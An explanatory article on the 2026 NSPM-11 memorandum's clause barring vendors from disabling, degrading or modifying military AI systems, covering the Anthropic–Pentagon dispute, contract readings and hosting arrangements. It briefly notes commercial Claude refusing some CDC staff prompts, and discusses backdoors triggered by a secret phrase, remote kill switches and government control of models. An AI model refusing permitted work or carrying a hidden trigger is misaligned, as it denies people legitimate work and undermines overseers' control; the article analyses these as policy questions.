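# The NSPM-11 Ban on AI Vendor Kill Switches and Unapproved Model Changes

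## The memorandum and the dispute behind it

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026, governs how the Pentagon, the US intelligence agencies and other federal agencies with a national security role buy, test and use artificial intelligence (AI). One sentence in it, the assurance clause, requires those agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Some commentators call the clause a ban on vendor "kill switches", a phrase that does not appear in the memorandum.

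The clause followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over two military uses that Anthropic refused to permit. NSPM-11 does not name Anthropic, but in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz both interpret the memorandum's demands on vendors in light of that dispute.

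### What NSPM-11 orders

A national security presidential memorandum is a written order from the president to the heads of federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can withdraw it. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, including the attorney general, the heads of the CIA and the FBI, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. Hegseth appears in the text as the Secretary of War because the administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025. The memorandum's collective name for the agencies it covers is the "national security enterprise". The White House published the text as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ends with standard limits. Agencies must carry it out within existing law and the funding Congress provides, and no outside party gains a right to enforce it in court.

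NSPM-11 is not addressed to any company, but it affects companies through their contracts with agencies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised AI suppliers to expect the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

Trump groups those policies under four pillars. Under "Adoption," agencies are to look for missions where AI would help, remove barriers to deploying it and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Under "Adaptation," they are to build on commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and use customized or in-house systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. "Assurance" covers reliability and control. It requires agencies to test the systems they adopt and includes the ban on outside interference that gives the assurance clause its name.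 "Accountability" forbids agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for keeping to those limits.

In the memorandum's opening section, Trump blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and promises a supply chain that no one can cut in wartime. This concern had a recent basis. When Anthropic sued the administration in March 2026, Claude was the only commercial AI system approved for classified use, according to Fox News in *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. Two months later, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, lists this among the administration's achievements.

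NSPM-11 replaces National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024. NSM-25 covered American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and the technology's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness", according to the full title given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The White House now calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened agencies with ideological mandates.

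Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changed. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, described a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, went further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissing the passages on constitutional rights as lip service. Michael Horowitz, who had previously run the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, saw more continuity than change, because Biden's memorandum also held human commanders responsible for what AI does. But he doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the new one.

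Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, noted that NSPM-11 changes who tests the models. Biden's framework sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. NSPM-11 moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. This is probably the largest practical change for companies that sell AI to the military, since a supplier can decline a voluntary test and still keep its contract.

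### How a model reaches the military

A large language model such as Claude is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce language and, when given access to other software, to carry out tasks. A developer trains the model to produce its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

A cloud company or defense contractor, rather than the developer, often runs the model for the military. It hosts the model on its own platform, inside a network with the right security clearance, and the agency's staff use it there. The vendor, the company that supplies an agency with a model or a system built on one, may therefore be a different company from the developer. The developer's contract may also be with the contractor rather than the Pentagon.

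The fullest public account of how the Pentagon gets and tests Claude is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. The order sets out facts that neither side contested. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands over a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it before anyone uses it in operations, giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its responses with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic answers questions and requests during testing but neither conducts nor supervises the tests.

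A deployed model is a particular version in operational use. Updating one differs from updating ordinary software because Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one after a new round of tests.

Developers limit what people can do with a model through technical safeguards and usage policies. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model, filters that block requests or responses, and monitoring for signs of misuse. A usage policy consists of contract terms in which the customer promises not to do certain things.

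A safeguard operates automatically, regardless of the customer's contract. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Claude Gov has lighter safeguards than the commercial version. Its monitoring component gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the component cannot block anything or alter the model's behavior.

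The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an agency broke its promise to follow the policy, Claude would keep working, and Anthropic might never find out.

### From partnership to deadline

Anthropic has worked on classified networks since June 2024 and says in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it was the first developer of frontier models to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the government used Claude for purposes including intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations.

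A Pentagon security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. A month later Anthropic announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Other AI companies also had close ties to the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain and that also concern OpenAI, Google and xAI.

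Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human involved. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon signed its agreements with the company, and the court found no sign that the Pentagon regarded them as a security risk at the time.

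The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon opened that platform in December 2025 to give its three million personnel commercial AI models, GovCIO Media reported in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Starting on December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language.

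On January 9, 2026, while those talks were still going on, Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. His AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) required the Pentagon to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the work of making a model reliably follow human intentions). The Pentagon was therefore asking developers to replace its models often while giving up any say over how it used them.

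Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) opposes autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but argued that current models made too many mistakes to control them safely. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

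The argument about surveillance was over what the law allows. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, across the whole population. Some of this is legal, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" allows it.

Pentagon officials replied that neither use was permitted anyway. They told reporters that humans stay involved in lethal decisions, that the military does not conduct domestic surveillance, and that private companies cannot dictate how the military uses their systems. If the officials were right about existing practice, Anthropic's two restrictions did not limit anything the Pentagon was doing at the time. Anthropic maintained that the restrictions had not affected a single government mission.

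The two sides disagreed over who would control the limit. The main rule on human judgment in the use of weapons is a 2023 Pentagon directive, as ABC News noted in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, and NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to issue a new version of this one, but a contract term would have stayed in force after such a change.

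The Pentagon also had a practical worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed at a meeting on December 4 that officials who needed an exception to one of the restrictions should call the company in real time. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it, or that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond what its usage policy implied.

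Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had other vendors, and they would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that allows the department to exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. Hegseth also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense.

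Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. This was a fair point about the threats, but it did not address the Pentagon's underlying claim that a supplier should not set limits on lawful operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and promised to help with the transition and to keep Claude available in the meantime so that no operation was disrupted.

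At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. In the same post, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

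Anthropic said that evening that it would go to court, and it did so in March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one of the two cases as still open in November 2026. The Pentagon has meanwhile been moving to other suppliers. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the transfer of its classified work was nearly complete.

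### Permission and control

The negotiations were about what the military may do with a model. Who can stop or change the model once an agency relies on it is a separate question, and a company can have influence over one without the other. For example, a vendor that has agreed to "any lawful use" may still run the servers and be able to shut the model off at any time, while a developer with a strict usage policy may be unable to reach a model on someone else's classified network.

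Anthropic's control over Claude was hardly an issue in the dispute before the announcements. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth did not suggest that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. On March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The memorandum became the government's main justification for the designation, and whether Anthropic could actually do so became a central issue in court.

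NSPM-11 followed three months later and treats the two matters separately. It settles little about permission and does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". It rules out unlawful surveillance, but this does not resolve Amodei's example of legally purchased data. It leaves the rules on autonomous weapons to Hegseth's revised directive. Nguyen observed that it also leaves open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

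The memorandum is much more definite about control. The assurance clause applies to every commercial supplier of a system the military depends on, including suppliers that have accepted all of the Pentagon's terms of use.

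## What the clause requires, word by word

The assurance clause is the middle sentence of section 2(c) of NSPM-11. The sentence before it requires agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, and the sentence after it requires them to test it. The clause is 54 words long, and NSPM-11 defines only two of its terms, "national security enterprise" and "AI".

### An order to agencies

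The clause begins with its purpose, "To protect American warfighters", and orders the national security enterprise to "ensure" a result "through contractual clauses or other means". The enterprise includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems. The order does not apply to companies, so a company that disabled a military AI system might breach its contract but would not violate the memorandum. The agency that had left the company able to do so would have failed to carry out the president's order.

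Many news reports wrongly described the clause as a direct prohibition. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, it "bars any company from disabling, degrading, or modifying" a system without prior approval. Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, and Lyskawa (2026), in *Trump Signs Memo To Speed Up AI Use For National Security*, made the same mistake. A company's obligations depend on its own contract. If that contract lets a vendor suspend its service at will, the vendor kept that right when Trump signed the memorandum and will have it until the agency renegotiates or ends the contract.

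In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the administration would have to put the policy into effect contract by contract. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, described the memorandum as guidance for the officials who negotiate, saying, "It depends on the contract you write."

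The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, introduced its own contract clause for language models on October 19, 2026. The clause is separate from NSPM-11, but the Pentagon could copy its structure. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides any conflicting policy or terms of service of the contractor. The contractor must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model. An assurance term written the same way would bind a developer that has no contract of its own with the Pentagon.

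The Pentagon's contracting offices also receive presidential policy through internal guidance. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October 2026 the department's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI.

Outsiders often cannot find out what a vendor has agreed to. In February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. The legal publication Lawfare noted that OpenAI did not identify the type of contract, which could have been a standard procurement contract, a more flexible agreement or a commercial deal with a contractor. Any account of OpenAI's obligations is incomplete without the contract's type and full text.

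### Removing a power

Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to interfere with a system in certain ways. "Capability" is the most demanding word in the clause, because a vendor with a remote off switch has the capability to disable the system even if it has never used the switch and has promised never to. If the clause banned only the act of interfering, the agency would have a legal claim only after the system had stopped. The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic likewise concerned what the company might do in the middle of an operation.

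The word "adversary" implies that the clause covers the practical ability to switch off an American military system, including by hacking, because no adversary has a legal right to do so. An agency also cannot sign a contract with an adversary, which probably explains why the drafters added "or other means".

A contract can forbid a company to disable a system, but the company would still have the technical ability to do so. This raises the question of why the clause names contracts as a way to comply.

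A contract can limit a vendor's power to disable a system in two ways. First, it can remove legal rights. A contract may let the vendor suspend service when a customer breaks its terms, and the agency can have that right deleted. Second, it can require technical changes. The vendor could agree to hand over the model weights, let government staff run the model and give up remote access. It would then be unable to disable the system even if it later wanted to.

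NSPM-11 sets no test of compliance, so an agency could accept a promise backed by penalties or insist on technical separation. Read literally, the clause requires separation, but complete separation is hard to achieve because whoever runs the servers can turn them off, and a commercial cloud company often runs them. Handing a model over to such a company, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, moves that power from the developer to another "commercial entity". To remove it from every company, the government would have to run the model on its own computers, with its own staff. Many agencies will probably settle for technical separation from the developer and a contractual promise from the host.

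The first forbidden capability is to "prevent use of" a system. The phrase refers to the system as a whole, so a contract that only restricts one use, such as mass surveillance, does not seem to conflict with it, because the model would keep working even if the agency broke the restriction. But if the contract also lets the vendor cut off a customer that breaks the restriction, the vendor has a legal power to prevent use of the whole system. An agency that follows the clause strictly would have to remove that power from the contract.

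### What government approval covers

The clause lists the forbidden capabilities as "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify". The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come right after "modify" and may apply to modification alone or to everything in the list.

If they apply only to modification, agencies must make sure that no company can stop or degrade a system, even with approval. If they apply to the whole list, a company may hold the power to stop a system as long as it cannot use that power without approval. One example is a shutdown control that works only after a government official enters a code.

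| Power held by a vendor | If approval covers only modification | If approval covers every act |
|---|---|---|
| To stop or degrade the system on its own | The agency must remove it | The agency must remove it |
| To stop or degrade the system only after the government approves | The agency must remove it | The agency may leave it |
| To materially modify the system on its own | The agency must remove it | The agency must remove it |
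| To materially modify the system only after the government approves | The agency may leave it | The agency may leave it |

The grammar favors applying the phrase about approval only to modification. The drafters separated the items with commas and put the phrase inside the last one, with no comma before it. American courts often apply a phrase in that position only to the words next to it, although they may read it more broadly because of context. This reading also makes some sense as policy. The Pentagon wants vendors to keep improving their models and needs a way to permit changes, but it has less reason to want vendors to be able to shut a system down.

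An agency might want a developer to stop a model on its behalf if an enemy broke into a system or the developer discovered a dangerous flaw. A cloud company also has to be able to take a system offline for routine maintenance. If approval covered only modification, the clause would forbid these arrangements even when the government had asked for them.

The administration's descriptions apply the approval condition to every act. The White House fact sheet described an order to ensure that no entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system "without prior approval". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, posted on social media that no entity would be able to "disable or degrade" a system without prior approval, according to Reuters' *US says it will speed development and use of AI* (2026). Kratsios did not mention modification, so the approval in that sentence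 can only refer to disabling and degrading. Nguyen also applied "without prior approval" to the whole list when summarizing the clause as a demand for no "kill switches".

These descriptions are good evidence of what the White House intended, but they are looser than the text. The fact sheet leaves out "prevent use of". It also omits "materially", which would extend the clause to even the smallest change. It refers to entities "commercial or otherwise", while the memorandum covers only commercial entities and adversaries, so a nonprofit developer might fall within the fact sheet's description but outside the memorandum. In advice to contractors, Crowell & Moring quoted the list without the phrase about approval, which makes even an approved modification look forbidden.

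Agencies will probably follow the White House and treat approval as covering every act, since this also gives them more flexibility. But a vendor would be unwise to rely on a fact sheet. It can avoid the problem if its contract states which shutdowns the government may approve.

The assurance clause requires approval, which is stronger than notice because the government can refuse a change. A vendor that owes only notice can go ahead over the customer's objection. GSA's clause, by contrast, requires notice of changes to a model and gives the buyer access to the successor and a chance to test it, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

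The clause requires "knowledge" as well as approval. An agency that signed a contract approving all future updates would not know what any particular update did. The word "knowledge" therefore suggests that blanket consent is not enough, and that the vendor must tell the agency what it is changing. The clause omits the word "prior", which both the fact sheet and Kratsios's post apply to approval. This leaves a little room to argue that the government could approve an emergency repair afterward, although "without" approval most naturally means without getting it first.

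### Terms the memorandum leaves undefined

"Materially" separates changes that need approval from those that do not, but NSPM-11 gives no measure of it. An agency could judge a change by how much of the model the vendor altered, or by how differently the model behaves in tests. These methods can give opposite answers, for example when a short edit to a model's standing instructions changes its behavior a great deal but leaves its weights the same.

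The drafters did not put "materially" before "degrade", so even slight degradation may count. The nearest thing to a definition is in the entry for "AI incident response", which covers "intentional or unintentional performance degradation" but does not specify whose measure of performance applies. A developer might close a security hole with a filter that also slows the system slightly. The developer would regard this as an improvement, but a unit that needs fast answers might regard it as degradation. If approval covered only modification, no official could permit the filter, however useful it was, which is another reason to doubt that the drafters meant approval to be so limited.

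The clause protects a system that "our men and women depend on for their missions". The sentence before it covers "all AI technologies adopted", so the drafters apparently meant a smaller group here. A system that selects targets clearly belongs in it. A chatbot that helps an office draft emails may not, and a trial project is harder to classify because staff can come to depend on it gradually. As that happens, a vendor's off switch could become unacceptable without any change to the contract or the software. The memorandum also directs agencies to buy models from several vendors. It is debatable whether a unit that can switch models within minutes depends on any one of them.

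"Our men and women" is also broader than "warfighters", the word used in the clause's opening phrase and the fact sheet. Since the order covers the intelligence agencies, it presumably protects civilian analysts as well as soldiers.

NSPM-11 does not specify which official can approve a change for the "Federal Government." It could be a contracting officer, a commander or a technical office. If several agencies use the same system, a vendor needs to know whether one of them can approve a change for all. The memorandum also sets no deadline for an answer and does not specify whether silence counts as approval or refusal, although it gives agencies 90 or 120 days for most of their other tasks. Slow approval could leave a known flaw in place and would make it harder to meet Hegseth's goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

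Later documents may settle some of this. The White House ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by early September 2026. It also ordered revised procurement processes and a joint assurance strategy by early October. *Harden It or Ship It?*, a guide for contractors from the law firm Ward & Berry, called the governance policy a likely source of future compliance requirements. Only people with the right clearance could read any definition in the classified annex.

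### The government keeps an off switch

The sentence before the assurance clause requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and Section 6 defines all four words. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions vary, even beyond those the system was built for. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Controllability is the ability to watch how a system runs and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary.

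The definitions of controllability and steerability don't specify who controls or steers the system. A system would count as controllable if its developer monitored it and switched it off when it misbehaved. The assurance clause prohibits that arrangement, at least where the developer could act without approval. Because the clause restricts only companies and adversaries, the government keeps the power to correct the system.

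Corrective action must sometimes include stopping a system that is causing harm. Nguyen writes that a system should be "controllable when it drifts" and "severable the moment it goes wrong". NSPM-11 therefore removes the vendor's off switch and requires the government to have one. The Department of Defense's earlier directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Hegseth has to revise, sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less damaging, but it is about weapons. NSPM-11's controllability requirement applies to all AI that the agencies adopt, including software for intelligence analysis and office work.

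Stopping a model is much easier than correcting it. An agency that runs the servers can turn them off, but changing a model's internal behavior usually takes training data, specialist staff and computing power that the developer has and the agency may not. An agency may therefore have full authority over a model and still need the developer's help to correct it. The memorandum partly acknowledges this problem by directing agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability and to develop their own expertise.

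### Legal force

NSPM-11 binds officials because they work for the president, who can overrule or dismiss those who ignore it. Under Section 7, the memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so a vendor cannot use it to sue an agency that took months to approve a security fix, and a soldier cannot use it to sue an agency that left a vendor's off switch in place.

The government cannot sue a company for violating the assurance clause either, because the clause imposes no duties on companies. It would have to rely on the contract or a statute. NSPM-11 does direct agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but only as far as the law permits and subject to temporary waivers.

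Agencies must also carry out the whole memorandum "consistent with applicable law", so the clause gives them no new power to seize a model's weights or rewrite a signed contract. To compel a developer to hand over a model, Hegseth would still need a law such as the Defense Production Act. Agencies may also be able to move fewer models onto government computers if Congress doesn't provide enough money.

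Section 7 does not take away rights that companies have from other sources. A vendor can still sue for breach of contract, or argue that an agency's action under NSPM-11 violated a statute or the Constitution.

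## The power to disable a deployed model

Whether a vendor can disable a model that the military uses depends mainly on who controls the computers it runs on. A computer has to load the model's weights and apply them to every prompt, and whoever controls that computer can stop the model, slow it down or decide who may use it. The steps an agency must take to comply with the assurance clause therefore depend on where its model runs.

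### Four hosting arrangements

| Where the model runs | Who can cut off a user | Who can stop the model | Who can slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own computers | The vendor or the agency | The vendor | The vendor |
| A cloud partner's computers in a government enclave | The partner or the agency | The partner | The partner |
| Government computers with no internet connection | The agency | The agency, or a time limit in the vendor's software | The agency |
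| Any computers, using openly published weights | Whoever runs the computers | Whoever runs the computers | Whoever runs the computers |

A vendor has the most power when it runs the model itself. The agency's staff type prompts into a website or program, which sends them over the internet to the vendor's data center and receives the answers. The weights never leave the vendor. The vendor can cut off one customer, without affecting others, by canceling the account or the digital key that identifies it. It can also degrade the system without stopping it by limiting the number of requests, moving the customer down the queue or substituting a weaker model.

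Developers sometimes cut customers off. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to end the use of Claude by firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. An agency can protect itself by deleting the vendor's right to suspend service from the contract, setting a minimum speed and requiring an official's consent before the vendor closes an account. These terms are only promises, so if "capability" in the assurance clause means technical ability, they would not be enough, and the agency would have to move the model to where the vendor cannot disable it.

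The second arrangement uses a government enclave, a closed group of servers that only approved users can reach. The developer delivers a copy of the weights to a cloud partner, which loads them onto machines in the enclave. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partners in this way. The developer can no longer stop the model directly unless the software in the enclave connects back to the developer. It may still have a contractual right to demand that the partner stop the model.

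The partner has the physical power to shut down the machines, close accounts or assign fewer chips to the model. To satisfy the clause, the agency would have to check that the developer has no remote connection, have the developer give up any right to order a shutdown, and forbid the partner from taking any of these steps without government approval.

The agency would also want to know how closely the two companies are tied. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeals court case against the Pentagon, lists Google and Amazon Web Services as each owning at least 10 percent of Anthropic. Both sell cloud computing to the government. A careful contract would bar either company from stopping a military model as a favor to Anthropic, though these ties do not mean that either would do so.

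When the weights are on government computers with no internet connection, no outside company can send the model a command. Cleared staff carry updates in by hand. The agency decides who uses the model, and its own hardware determines how fast the model runs. A vendor could keep some power only through something built in before delivery, such as a program that stops working on a certain date or encrypted weights that need a new key every year. To prevent that, the agency would have to inspect the software that runs the model, hold the keys itself and get a license that cannot expire during a mission.

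This arrangement is expensive because the government has to supply the chips, buildings and specialists. The White House ordered a plan, due by early September 2026, to give national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities. Under the memorandum, that work depends on funding from Congress. Agencies will probably have to keep some models with commercial hosts until the government has more capacity of its own.

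A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download can later take down the download page or change the license for later versions, but it cannot disable or alter the copies people already have. NSPM-11 allows agencies to use these models. An agency that keeps a verified copy on its own machines needs to change little to meet the assurance clause. But if it uses the same model through a company's online service, that company can cut off its access, as any other host could.

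Open weights also help attackers. An adversary can download the same file and look for inputs that make the model fail. The assurance clause covers adversaries as well as companies, so publishing the weights solves the problem of company control but may increase the risk from adversaries. An agency could reduce this risk by customizing its copy and controlling who can send prompts to it.

The government can always stop its own staff from using a model without the vendor's cooperation, even when the vendor runs it. Federal agencies did this with Anthropic's models within days of Trump's February 27 order, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall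 blocks to keep anyone there from reaching it.

### The Pentagon's claims about Claude

In his March 2 memorandum, Michael wrote about Claude as though Anthropic were still running it. He claimed the company could disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines". He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system or change what it does. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

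To shut off a running model, Anthropic would need a connection to it or to the machine it runs on. A backdoor might also use a connection, but a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave when it encounters a secret phrase, which would work offline. The drift Michael described could happen only if the model kept learning from Anthropic's data after delivery.

Michael did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this. The district court found that the Pentagon's official record did not describe the technical means, even in general terms. But Michael repeated the shutdown claim in a March 17 declaration to the court, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

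Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public sector business. They said that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the prompts. Anthropic added in its brief to the appeals court that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log into a Pentagon system to change a running model.

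They also described deployed models as static, which answers the claim about drift. The weights are a fixed set of numbers, and answering prompts does not change them. New data from Anthropic can affect Claude only if the company trains a new version and the Pentagon decides to install it. A static model can still become less useful, for example because its training data does not cover a weapon that an enemy introduced later. But changes in the world cause this decline, and Anthropic could not use it to sabotage an operation.

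Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, and the court did not inspect any machines. It accepted the account because the government offered no evidence against it. The lack of contrary evidence is still fairly strong support, since the Pentagon and its contractors controlled the systems and could have looked for a connection. Michael told the court that the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

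The government changed its argument on March 24. In a second declaration, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. But the appeals court had asked both sides how Claude works once the Pentagon deploys it, and by late April Michael had submitted a declaration there listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery.

One part of that declaration concerned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied in its brief that these engineers could reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon let them in, and would work under its supervision. An insider could misuse this access, but the Pentagon can refuse entry, watch the work or end it. An agency could comply with the assurance clause here by controlling entry and approving each change before it takes effect.

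By the summer, government lawyers in the California case were writing that Anthropic's real-time access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, covered the July 30 hearing live. There, Michael Mongan, representing Anthropic, argued that the government began to focus on the company's control over models before deployment only after the company showed that it had no control over them once they were deployed. James Harlow, for the government, argued that Anthropic could build new restrictions into future versions without telling the Pentagon.

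In her order of August 27, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude in national security systems. She ruled for the company on most of its claims, while the appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. Her finding about access matters for NSPM-11 whichever court was right about the law. Trump signed the memorandum after Michael had warned of a shutdown by Anthropic, but on this evidence the company had no kill switch in those systems.

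The finding concerns only Anthropic's access to models in national security systems. It does not cover commercial versions of Claude on Anthropic's own servers, other developers' arrangements with the Pentagon, or what Anthropic's cloud partners could do to a model that runs on their machines.

### Outages, licenses and cloud companies

If a software fault takes a data center offline and a military model stops answering, that does not by itself show that an agency failed to comply with the assurance clause, which is about the power that companies have. Other parts of NSPM-11 deal with accidents. They order security measures and tests to protect the "availability" of AI systems, and they define incident response to include recovery from technical malfunctions.

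But an outage can reveal a power that the clause forbids. If a fault at a vendor's data center can stop a model, the vendor can probably stop it on purpose. The agency may also find it hard to tell an accident from a deliberate act, because the vendor has the records. During a dispute, a vendor could slow the service and blame heavy demand. The agency can guard against this by requiring access to the records and keeping a second copy of the model running somewhere else.

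The harm from an outage depends on how the model is used. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. Losing Claude without warning would have slowed the people who relied on it, perhaps badly, but would not have disabled a weapon. An outage would be more dangerous if the military gave a model direct control of equipment.

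An expired license can stop a model even on a computer with no internet connection. Some commercial software checks the date and shuts down when the license ends unless the customer enters a new code. A vendor that controlled those codes could disable a military model by withholding a new one. The assurance clause almost certainly forbids this arrangement, because it would give the vendor the power to prevent use of the system. The agency would need software without a time limit, or enough codes in advance to last until it could replace the model.

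If the license ends but the software doesn't enforce it, the model keeps running and the vendor has to rely on the law. Federal law generally lets a copyright owner seek money from the government for unauthorized use, but not a court order to stop it. Copyright may not protect model weights at all, though a vendor might have other claims under its contract. Still, the vendor has much less power than one whose software shuts itself down. An agency could avoid this dispute by negotiating a right to keep using the model for a fixed period after the license ends.

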